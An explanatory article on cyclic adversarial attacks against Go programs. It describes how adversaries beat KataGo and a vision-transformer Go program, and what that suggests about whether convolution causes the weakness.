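# Cyclic attacks on a vision-transformer Go program

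## The cyclic attack and why convolution was suspected

A cyclic attack leads a Go program to form a closed ring of stones, misjudge the ring's safety and lose it. Researchers found the attack in 2022 by training a weak program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and this seemed a plausible cause of the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a network without that restriction, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

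### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill either one first, because a stone played there would have no liberties while the group would still have one in the other eye. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture its attackers, even though its stones may stay on the board for a long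 time. Sometimes two opposing groups without eyes surround each other and race to capture, and in simple cases a player can predict the winner by counting each side's liberties.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Given a position, the network puts a probability on each possible next move and estimates which player will win. The search then explores continuations, adding one position at a time to a growing tree. It starts each time from the position on the board and walks down the tree, and at each of its own turns it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

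V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions examined so far after *c*, and P(c) is the network's probability for *c*. N counts the positions in the tree from the current point of the walk downwards, n(c) counts those from *c* downwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side and follows the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages and starts again from the top of the tree. When the search ends, the program favours the move under which it has examined the most positions.

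The program's search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) attacked a 2022 KataGo network, which the later work calls base-victim. The paper estimates that this network plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than any human beyond 128 visits.

KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play). Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and its win estimates towards the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

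### Training an adversary

An adversary is a network trained only to beat one particular program, the victim. In the game, it can only place stones or pass. Wang and colleagues trained one by adapting KataGo's own training method. Their adversary played against a victim whose network stayed frozen. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

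The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would plan against itself instead of the victim. So wherever the victim is to move in the adversary's search tree, the search samples a reply from the move probabilities given by the victim's network. This perfectly models a victim that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that reruns the victim's whole search each time, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

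The method requires what the researchers call gray-box access. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but cannot see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

The adversary's network began with random weights, and a random network loses almost every game to KataGo. It could still learn something from lost games, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point. Wang and colleagues also started it against easy opponents, early KataGo networks playing without search, and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. Towards the end of training, they increased base-victim's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

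A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in force. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary against the patched program. This second adversary, called base-adversary in the later work, learned the cyclic attack. Its training took about 2,220 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 14% of the researchers' estimate for base-victim.

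### One attack, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, analyzed a typical game, and the record is on the project's website under *Game analysis*. The victim plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and is patched so that it cannot pass early. The adversary plays White.

White's first moves are poor. By move 9 the victim, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a human expert would agree that Black is well ahead. At move 20 White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. This is the inside group, around which the ring will form, and by ordinary judgement it is dead. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges, and Black takes the centre.

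Black surrounds the inside group, and the surrounding stones join into a loop called the cyclic group. At move 74 White begins a second encirclement outside the loop and gradually closes it over more than a hundred moves. Black often plays elsewhere in the meantime. Pelrine suspects Black does this because it is already strong in the area, so White's moves there do not seem to need a response.

The ring now has White stones on both sides, with the inside group within it and the encirclement around it. It has neither two eyes nor a connection to another Black group. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with one straightforward move and won by a huge margin. After move 189, Black could no longer save the ring, and another 109 moves of play did not change the result.

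A victim has several ways to escape before that point. In six of the ten lost adversary games that Pelrine examined, the victim had broken through the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to do so. Capturing the inside group can also help the victim, since the points that group occupied become liberties of the ring. However, according to *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website, an adversary may play back into the emptied space and set up a new inside group.

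An amateur would see the danger because the position is an ordinary life-and-death problem. The ring is cut off, lacks two eyes and is running out of liberties, so Black has to use a move to save it. No rule of Go changes because the stones form a loop. Pelrine thought the saving moves would be trivial for a human of the victim's usual strength, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them.

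By contrast, the victim's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapses just one move before the capture. In a game against a victim with 4,096 visits, which *Game analysis* follows in detail, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% again at move 254. It then fell, rose and fell again before the adversary, playing Black, captured the ring at move 273.

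### Results against KataGo and other programs

Base-adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against base-victim at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. When Wang and colleagues raised the victim's search to one million visits, the adversary still won 82% of 50 games, using only 600 visits itself. At ten million victim visits it won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%. More search helps the victim, but too slowly to be a practical defence, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, each the last position from which it could still have won. When they let it search a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

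The same adversary loses to beginners. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. On KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Even so, it clearly does not beat KataGo by playing better Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary from the research organisation FAR AI, takes this as evidence against the common hope that such weaknesses disappear once a system is capable enough.

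People can also carry out the attack. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, also on the project's website, records wins against KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, each with 100,000 visits a move. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. In the remaining game, the bot lost the ring as usual but had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a top human player would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

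Other Go programs share the weakness. With no further training, base-adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, a third open-source program, both at superhuman settings. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicted these opponents' moves. The win rates are low, but a novice-level player should not win any of these games. Wang and colleagues also report that other people reproduced the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

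Tseng and colleagues add another program, Golaxy, to the list. The evidence on Golaxy is thinner because it is a video of Golaxy and FineArt misjudging test positions that contain rings, rather than a lost game. Tony Wang described the video in early 2023 in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Because so many programs share this fault, it may come from something else they have in common. One candidate was the convolutional neural network (CNN) that forms each program's backbone, the main body of the network between the input and the layers that give moves and win estimates. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so their use of a CNN is an inference. Tseng and colleagues say only that the two probably follow the same design principles as the others. Self-play was another candidate, and Tony Wang raised both possibilities in the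 LessWrong discussion.

### Wu's explanation

Wu, KataGo's developer, suspected convolution. Writing in the same discussion under the name "polytope", Wu suggested that a CNN learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

In a network built from 3×3 convolutions, each layer computes new values for a point from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels one step per layer, and information about a large group has to pass from stone to stone. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to keep running totals. At each stone, it adds the stone's own liberties to the total arriving from the east and passes the sum west, and it does the same in the other directions. Adding a stone's own liberties to the totals arriving from every side then gives the count for the whole group.

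This works as long as the group contains no loops. In a row of 20 stones with four liberties in total, every liberty reaches every stone by exactly one path, so each stone arrives at four. Branches don't change this, since there is still only one path between any two stones. But if the 20 stones form a square ring, six points to a side, again with four liberties, the totals keep circulating. After 20 steps the clockwise and anticlockwise totals have each gone all the way round and reached four, so a stone that adds them up gets at least eight. After 40 steps it gets at least 16, so a group about to run out of liberties appears to have plenty.

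A correct rule would have to track which stones it had already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and the network would rarely need it in ordinary play. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to cover a whole one. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple rule would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

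The LessWrong post expressed doubt that this could be the whole story, because KataGo does solve simpler life-and-death problems with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports the idea, since KataGo fails only when there is also a large ring. In many of the misjudged positions, the error went away when Wu edited the stones so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, even though the inside group was still surrounded. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring without changing the best next moves or the safety of any group, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically.

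These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but much weaker evidence that the cause is a running count passed between neighbours. A different faulty rule could also fail on loops, and nobody had found the counting procedure inside the network. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main reason was convolution together with the scarcity of large rings.

A vision transformer (ViT) offers a way to test whether convolution is at fault. It divides the board into patches, and in each layer every patch can use information from every other, so information about one side of a ring can reach the other side directly. If the fault came from relaying counts from stone to stone, a ViT might not have it. Wu declined to predict the outcome, writing "I genuinely have no idea", and knew of nobody who had tried a transformer in Go.

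## How the transformer Go program was built and how strong it was

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional backbone with a vision transformer and trained the new program, ViT-victim, from random weights on games against itself. It reached roughly the level of the best human professionals, but only with far more search than KataGo needs.

### How information crosses the board

In Wu's square ring of 20 stones, opposite corners are ten steps apart along the stones, so 3×3 convolutions need ten layers to relay a count from one corner to the other. A ViT can connect the two corners in a single layer.

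The mechanism for this is self-attention. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers, and from each list it computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update patch *i*, it compares that patch's query q(i) with the key k(j) of every patch *j* and turns the results into weights:

w(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all patches *m*, so the weights for patch *i* add up to 1. Patch *i* then receives the average of all the patches' values, weighted by w. Distance on the board does not appear in the formula. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. A small network then processes each patch separately.

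Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT for classifying images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They point out that every layer of a CNN has the two-dimensional neighbourhood built in, while a ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from scratch. A ViT adds a learned list of numbers to each patch to mark its position, but at the start of training these lists contain no information about which patches are adjacent. A little locality remains because the network groups neighbouring points into patches, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes. In ViT-victim a patch is only two points wide, much smaller than the rings in cyclic attacks.

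KataGo's CNN also uses some information from the whole board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) added global pooling at two or three places in the network. Global pooling takes the average and the maximum of certain values over the whole board and passes them to every point. But every point receives the same summary, which does not show which stones connect to which, so the network still relies mostly on its convolutions to follow a ring.

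A ViT could also learn to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, but its structure does not force it to, so it can be used to test Wu's explanation. The test also depends on the training games, because a ViT that learned from KataGo's games might copy KataGo's misjudgements. Other transformer networks for Go had learned from games by CNN programs and humans. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* wrote that a ViT trained from scratch on new self-play games would give "a cleaner answer". Tseng and colleagues did this, training ViT-victim only on games that ViTs had played.

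### One position through the network

ViT-victim receives the same input as KataGo, with 22 yes-or-no features for each point and 19 numbers for the whole game. The features record the stones, the recent moves and some tactical information. Wu's list of the 18 features in an earlier version of KataGo includes whether a stone has one, two or three liberties, so neither kind of network has to calculate the liberties of a group with three or fewer. The 19 numbers cover the rules in force and which of the last five moves were passes.

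A 19×19 board does not divide evenly into 2×2 patches, so the program pads it with zeros to 20×20. It also copies the 19 overall numbers to every point, which gives each point 22 + 19 = 41 numbers. The padded board has 100 patches of four points, and each patch has 4 × 41 = 164 numbers. The network multiplies each patch's numbers by learned weights to get 384 numbers, then adds the numbers that mark the patch's position.

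The 100 lists then pass through 16 layers. Each layer has six attention heads, whose queries and keys are 64 numbers long, and each head computes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. The layer adds the heads' output to each patch's list. The small network then expands the list to 1,536 numbers, reduces it back to 384 and adds the result to the list. Each layer has about 1.8 million parameters (learned numbers), and the 16 layers account for most of the program's 29 million.

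After the last layer, the program splits each patch's list into four lists, one per point, and drops the padding. This leaves 384 numbers for each point of the 19×19 board, in the format KataGo's backbone produces. KataGo's usual output layers turn these numbers into move probabilities, a win estimate and the other predictions. Wu describes these layers as using global pooling and 1×1 convolutions, which work on one point at a time. ViT-victim therefore has no convolution that could pass a count from a stone to its neighbour.

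The researchers chose the patch size and other dimensions by training networks with 21 different combinations on existing KataGo games and comparing how quickly they learned. They then started training again from random weights.

### Training on its own games

For self-play, Tseng and colleagues used KataGo's example settings with a few changes. KataGo varies the rules between games, but ViT-victim trained only under Tromp-Taylor rules, as the adversaries had. It also played no games on rectangular boards.

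KataGo also starts 14% of its self-play games from hand-chosen positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play. The researchers did not have these positions, so they trained ViT-victim without them. Because KataGo's collection had included positions from the cyclic attack since December 2022, leaving it out meant that ViT-victim, like base-victim before it, had no special training against the attack.

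Small networks produce games faster, so the researchers began with a 4-layer ViT and moved to 8 and then 16 layers. They tracked progress in Elo ratings, where a player who is D points stronger is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games, and a 400-point lead about 91%. The gains below are for play with 256 visits.

The 4-layer network trained for 64 GPU-days. The 8-layer network first trained for 2 GPU-days on the 4-layer network's latest games, which made it 175 Elo stronger than the 4-layer network. Training on its own self-play games then added about 264 Elo and brought its total training to 301 GPU-days.

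The 16-layer network first trained on games from both smaller networks. Partway through, its win estimates were still improving on the training games but getting worse on others, and its play was weakening. The researchers then had it draw from a larger pool of games at a time. After 22 GPU-days it was 286 Elo stronger than the 8-layer network. It then played against itself, and after 172 GPU-days in total it had gained only another 18 Elo. This version is ViT-victim.

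Despite the slow finish, the design appears to have had room to improve. A separate 16-layer ViT, trained on games by KataGo's stronger CNNs, was an estimated 277 Elo stronger than ViT-victim at 300 visits. Longer self-play also added about 100 Elo, but the researchers had already tested the earlier version and kept it.

They put the cost of the whole run at 563 GPU-days, which is an idealized figure. The run actually took 1,247 GPU-days, because they ran the networks with 32-bit numbers when 16-bit numbers would have been much faster. Even the higher figure is under 6% of the 21,681 GPU-days that they estimate for base-victim. (This estimate for base-victim is higher than the one by Wang and colleagues, partly because it allows for the heavier search in KataGo's later training.)

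### The convolutional control

ViT-victim and base-victim differ so much in training that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the backbone. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained their own CNN, control-victim, with similar settings. It has 10 blocks, each with two convolutions, and about 3 million parameters. They used the 4-layer ViT's training settings for the first 29 GPU-days, then the 8-layer ViT's settings until training ended at 121 GPU-days.

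The CNN learned faster than the 4-layer ViT and levelled off at a slightly higher strength than the 8-layer ViT, which has five times as many parameters. It was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The researchers did not train a CNN to match the 16-layer ViT, so control-victim is about 300 Elo weaker than ViT-victim and closer in strength to the 8-layer ViT.

ViTs thus seem less suited to Go than CNNs, at least with this much training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found something similar with images. Their ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size after training on a mid-sized collection, but matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. A ViT has to learn from examples what a CNN has built in, and this may have slowed its learning in Go as well. The evidence from chess is mixed. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Czech, Blüml and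 Kersting in which CNNs played better than ViTs for the same computation per move, but they also cite a transformer version of Leela Chess Zero that won a major computer chess cup.

### Estimated strength

The researchers rated ViT-victim by playing it against four KataGo networks with varying amounts of search. At 32,768 visits, it was rated 1,125 Elo above base-victim without search, which Wang and colleagues had estimated at 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professional players. Adding the two figures gives ViT-victim a rating of 3,863. At 65,536 visits, the estimate is 3,974.

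The highest rating any human had reached on the site by May 2024 was 3,877. If the estimates are accurate, ViT-victim with 32,768 visits is about as strong as that player, and with 65,536 visits it would win about 64% of their games.

The accuracy of these ratings depends on the figure of 2,738, which Wang and colleagues estimated through comparisons with other programs. They began with a version of ELF OpenGo that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that this program, with 80,000 visits, would beat the strongest living player at least 90% of the time, so they rated it 400 points above that player's 3,845. A later version of ELF OpenGo was 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was about equal to that version. Finally, they estimated that base-victim without search was 1,657 points weaker than this KataGo network with 80,000 visits. They extrapolated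 about half of that gap from games at 1,600 visits.

By the paper's calculation, 20 wins out of 20 establish only that the win rate is at least about 83%. If the true rate were 83%, every rating in the chain would drop by roughly 120 points, and ViT-victim would be slightly below the human record even at 65,536 visits. The ratings could also be too low, since the 90% win rate was a minimum. As a rough check, a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked alongside top-100 European players on the KGS server. This fits the estimate of a weak professional.

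ViT-victim can therefore fairly be called superhuman only at the highest search settings, and even then by a small margin. KataGo is much stronger for a given number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate base-victim's rating at 4,500 with 512 visits, over 500 points higher than ViT-victim's when ViT-victim uses 128 times as many visits.

Doubling ViT-victim's search from 32,768 to 65,536 visits adds 111 points to its rating. If each halving below 32,768 visits lowered its rating by about the same amount, it would be rated near 3,200 at 512 visits. That is still a professional rating, but hundreds of points below the best humans.

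### Games against people

Tseng and colleagues also put ViT-victim on KGS, using 65,536 visits per move. They split the search into 64 parallel threads so it would answer faster, which weakened it somewhat. They estimate this version's rating at 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games and peaked at ninth place on the server, ahead of several KataGo bots and behind others whose settings are unknown. Most games were against humans, and it usually gave them a handicap of one to six stones. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so the ranking mainly shows that the program is much stronger than good amateurs.

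For a harder test, the researchers paid two professionals to play three games against the same version. Yilun Yang (7-dan) had 90 minutes plus overtime and lost by 12 points. Ryan Li (4-dan) played two faster games, with five minutes each plus overtime, and won the first.

Li opened that game with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated sequence of corner moves. According to the move-by-move account on *Vision transformer*, the program made serious mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38, was well behind by move 61, and eventually resigned without catching up. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening until its developer added positions from it to the training games. ViT-victim's training left out these positions, along with other hand-chosen ones.

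For the second game, Li agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger, a known weakness of the program. The game was close and Li led for long stretches, but the program won by four points. Three games are too few to estimate a rating precisely, and one of the program's two wins came under this restriction. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that such weaknesses might lower the program's true rating, but judge that it generally plays at a strong professional level.

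## How the attacks on the transformer program went

ViT-victim lost to cyclic attacks in three tests. Without further training, base-adversary won a few games against it. A version of base-adversary fine-tuned against ViT-victim won most of its games, even when ViT-victim searched enough to match the best human players. Kellin Pelrine then beat the program by hand. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the project, that they had expected a ViT to do better.

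### The original adversary, unchanged

Base-adversary had trained only against CNNs. Tseng and colleagues played it against ViT-victim without further training, using 600 visits per move for base-adversary and 512 for ViT-victim. Base-adversary won 2.5% of the games.

A 2.5% win rate is low, but it is far too high for a player as weak as base-adversary. By the Elo formula, someone who wins 2.5% of games is about 640 points weaker than the opponent. ViT-victim's rating at 512 visits is very roughly 3,200, so a player who got this result by ordinary means would be rated around 2,560, not far below a weak professional. Base-adversary plays like a novice and loses to amateurs, and its small advantage in visits cannot make up for that.

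The project's page *Vision transformer* shows eight games between base-adversary and ViT-victim, chosen so that base-adversary wins half and loses half. Base-adversary won four by 86.5 to 130.5 points and lost the other four by 261.5 to 337.5 points. The board has only 361 points, so ViT-victim took most of it when the cyclic attack failed.

The result resembles base-adversary's 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which uses a CNN. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the adversary's search could use ViT-victim's own network to predict ViT-victim's replies, but had to use KataGo's network to predict ELF OpenGo's.

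Some attacks on KataGo do not carry over to ViT-victim. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that induces a December 2023 KataGo network to give away two stones needlessly, then uses the capture to revive a dead group. This "gift" attack beat that network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It won no games against ViT-victim, even when ViT-victim had only four visits per move, and it did no better against base-victim. This failure makes the cyclic attack's few wins more informative, because it shows that learning to beat a KataGo network is not enough for an adversary to win games against ViT-victim.

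### Fine-tuning against ViT-victim

Base-adversary did better when ViT-victim searched less, which gave the researchers a starting point for a stronger attack. They copied base-adversary's network and continued training it against ViT-victim. The result, ViT-adversary, is a small CNN with about 1 million parameters, compared with ViT-victim's 29 million. The researchers included base-adversary's old games in the initial training data because the network would have overfit to a small pool of new games.

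ViT-victim started at one visit per move. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, the researchers doubled the visits, eventually reaching 2,048. The threshold was 75% until ViT-victim had 256 visits and 90% after that. Games take longer to generate when the victim searches more, so it was then more efficient for the adversary to learn as much as possible before moving up. The researchers also used the rule against early passing in adversary training whenever the victim had fewer than 100 visits.

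After 262 GPU-days, ViT-victim had reached 1,024 visits, but the adversary was winning about 14% more often in training than in separate test games. The victim's settings differed between training and testing. KataGo's usual training settings, for example, make the choice of moves more random and omit a rule favoring moves whose value the search has established more reliably. The researchers brought the training settings closer to the test settings, and the adversary's win rate in training fell.

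The researchers then moved ViT-victim back from 1,024 visits to 256. The adversary's win rate had dropped only slightly each time the visits doubled, so they expected that skill learned with less compute at low visits would carry over to high visits. With more training, the adversary got back to 1,024 visits and beyond. They stopped after 409 GPU-days, when it was winning often against ViT-victim at 32,768 visits.

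ViT-adversary won 78% of the games in the main test, with 600 visits per move against ViT-victim's 65,536. The victim's visit count was 32 times the most it had during the adversary's training. About half of an adversary's visits run the victim's network to predict replies, so only around 300 of the 600 used ViT-adversary's own network.

A player who beat ViT-victim 78% of the time at this setting by playing better Go would be rated almost 4,200, well above the human record. ViT-adversary does not seem to lose like such a player. Of ten randomly chosen games on *Vision transformer*, it won seven, by 61.5 to 121.5 points, and lost three, by 100.5, 118.5 and 267.5. Even a player much weaker than ViT-victim would rarely lose by 100 points to an opponent it could beat more than three-quarters of the time.

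More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but not efficiently. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues played each program against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed, and measured how quickly extra search overcame the copy. ViT-victim needed more search to overcome ViT-adversary than its own copy.

### One game against ViT-adversary

*Vision transformer* describes one of the seven wins in detail. ViT-victim plays White with 65,536 visits and the adversary plays Black.

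Black starts to claim space in the centre at move 17 and has built the inside group there by move 49. White spends much of the game surrounding this group while Black closes in from outside, and White's surrounding stones join into a ring at move 248. Little open space remains. Black's other stones are low along the edges, and White holds a huge central area, made up mostly of the ring and the stones around it.

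By move 255 White has captured the inside group. Tseng and colleagues note that in all of their illustrated cyclic attacks, including one by ViT-adversary, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it in time. In this game, though, Black plays back into the emptied space and sets up a new inside group, as base-adversary sometimes did against KataGo. From move 283 White can no longer save the ring. Black captures it at move 335 and wins by 82.5 points after 385 moves.

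In the KataGo game that Pelrine analyzed, the victim had more than a hundred moves to save a ring that already existed. Here, much of the board is already full when the ring closes, and the ring is beyond saving only 35 moves later.

### How its style differs

Tseng and colleagues compared the adversaries' styles with heat maps. For each adversary, they took board positions from games it had won, at the moment it captured the ring. They rotated and reflected these boards so that the rings lay in the same area, then counted how often each point belonged to the ring, the inside group or the other stones.

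Base-adversary tends to leave a line of stones near the edge of the board, outside the ring. ViT-adversary moves the ring into the centre and surrounds it with another boundary of stones. It also tends to build smaller inside groups and fill more of the board. This fits the recorded games, in which ViT-adversary's seven wins lasted between 351 and 438 moves, while base-adversary's four wins against the same program lasted between 308 and 328.

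The writer Gwern, who had suspected that convolution caused the vulnerability, accepted in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this looked wrong. But Gwern added that the attack on the ViT looked "distinctly different", and suggested that the original form of the attack might still be in some sense peculiar to convolution.

The difference in appearance only weakly supports this idea, because cyclic attacks on different CNNs also vary widely. An adversary trained against a May 2024 KataGo network forms a large, oblong ring. Another, trained against a KataGo network that the researchers had repeatedly hardened against cyclic attacks, builds a tiny diamond-shaped inside group and leads its victim to surround it with a square. Each adversary learns whatever works against its own victim. To a human player these are all the same attack, and someone who knows how to answer one almost certainly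 knows how to answer the others. Base-adversary's original style also won some games against ViT-victim, so that style does not work only against convolutional networks.

### A win by hand

Pelrine played against the version of ViT-victim that had faced the two professionals, with 65,536 visits and 64 parallel search threads. Pelrine studied game records beforehand and played without computer help.

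By move 56 Pelrine, playing White, had set up a loosely surrounded square group to serve as the inside group. Its shape followed one that base-adversary had used in some of its wins over ViT-victim. White then gradually enclosed the surrounding black stones, keeping plenty of liberties on its own enclosing groups so that Black would have to start early to capture one and break out, which it did not do. From around move 176 White filled in the ring's liberties and pressed Black into making the last connections that closed it. After move 208 Black could not save the ring, and the program resigned at move 244.

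Tseng and colleagues call this the easiest of the attacks that Pelrine reproduced by hand. The others targeted the December 2023 KataGo network:

| Attack reproduced by hand | Victim's visits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 1 | Won; several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Cyclic attack with a narrow, fixed shape | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Cyclic attack with a large ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
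| Cyclic attack on ViT-victim | 65,536 | Won; the easiest to carry out |

The visit counts make ViT-victim look more fragile relative to KataGo than it is. The KataGo network needs only 64 visits to reach an estimated rating of 3,951, about 100 points more than this version of ViT-victim has with 65,536. It had also trained for a year on positions from cyclic attacks, while ViT-victim had not trained on any. Pelrine's win therefore doesn't show that transformers are easier to attack than CNNs. As a human player, Pelrine exploited the weakness without the adversary's main advantage, being able to run the victim's network and predict its replies.

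### What the attack cost

The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 GPU-days that the researchers report for training ViT-victim. But it started from base-adversary, which had already taken 2,223 GPU-days to train. The two stages together took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the figure for ViT-victim.

The figures for ViT-victim and the fine-tuning are idealized, because the researchers adjusted both for their use of slower 32-bit numbers. The table also gives the amounts they actually used.

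| | Adjusted GPU-days | Share of victim's training | GPU-days actually spent | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-victim | 563 | 100% | 1,247 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning ViT-adversary | 409 | 73% | 711 | 57% |
| ViT-adversary, including base-adversary | 2,632 | 467% | 2,934 | 235% |

By either measure, the complete attack took more compute than training its victim. The attacks on KataGo's main networks took much less compute relative to their targets. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training base-adversary took about 10% as much compute as training base-victim, and that the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 9% as much as its target, including the compute for the earlier adversaries it descended from.

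The difference comes mostly from the victims, because ViT-victim had only about a fortieth as much training as base-victim. ViT-adversary's total of 2,632 GPU-days is ordinary for these adversaries and equals only 12% of base-victim's training. Attacking a ViT trained for as long as base-victim might take more compute, but nobody has trained one, so the 12% should not be read as an estimate for that attack.

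Because the attack used so much computing, its 78% win rate doesn't show that ViT-victim can be beaten from scratch with little computing. One of the researchers' standards for a robust program is that an attacker should need a lot of computing to beat it. That amount has a simple upper limit, since anyone can repeat the program's own training and get an equal opponent that wins half the games. For ViT-victim this would take 563 GPU-days. The attack won more often than that but used more than four times as much computing. The evidence of a flaw is that ViT-victim loses to an opponent that plays badly in every other respect, and does so through a blunder an amateur would avoid.

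An attacker who already has base-adversary needs only the 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, which is still equal to a large share of the compute used to train ViT-victim. Fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days for the attack on the May 2024 KataGo network and 1,098 for the attack with the narrow, fixed shape.

### The same attacks on a convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues played ViT-adversary against control-victim, their own CNN, to test whether the attack relied on a fault peculiar to transformers or on the weakness that CNNs share. Control-victim was highly vulnerable too, although ViT-adversary had never trained against it. The researchers conclude that the attack is not specific to one type of network.

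Control-victim is weaker than ViT-victim, but this probably explains little, since ViT-adversary does not win through general strength. A more serious complication is that ViT-adversary began as base-adversary, which had learned to beat a CNN, and may have kept some of that ability while adapting to the ViT. An adversary trained from random weights against ViT-victim alone would give a cleaner test. Even so, the attack carried over in both directions. Base-adversary, trained only against CNNs, won some games against the ViT, and ViT-adversary still beat a CNN after training against the ViT.

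### Weakness over the course of training

The researchers also played both adversaries against earlier saved versions of ViT-victim and control-victim, at 1 and 256 visits per move. In both programs the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading.

The researchers twice switched ViT-victim to a larger network. Each new network started with random weights, and at first the adversaries won less often against it, probably because the attack needs an opponent that plays sensibly enough to surround the inside group. The weakness returned quickly while the new network was learning from the smaller networks' games, before it had played any of its own. Those games came from programs that already had the weakness, so the three sizes of ViT are not three independent cases of it.

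Tseng and colleagues plotted each saved version's strength against its losses to base-adversary and found that the stronger versions tended to lose more often. At a given amount of search, further training made the programs stronger against ordinary opponents but weaker against base-adversary. More search greatly reduced the losses: base-adversary won at most about a fifth of its games against any of these versions at 256 visits, but far more at one visit.

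If ViT-victim had the fault because of its short training, the fault should have started to shrink as the program improved, but it did not over the training that the researchers measured. Base-victim, which had trained far more, still had the fault too. A much longer run might still change the result for a ViT, but these measurements give no evidence that it would.

In the same comparison, control-victim became vulnerable to base-adversary at a lower playing strength than the ViTs did, so at equal strength the ViT lost somewhat less often. Tseng and colleagues suggest that ViTs may be marginally more robust. The gap could also exist because base-adversary learned its attack on a CNN and is better adapted to one. With only one training run for each type of network, the difference is too small to settle which explanation is right.

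## What the result shows about the cause

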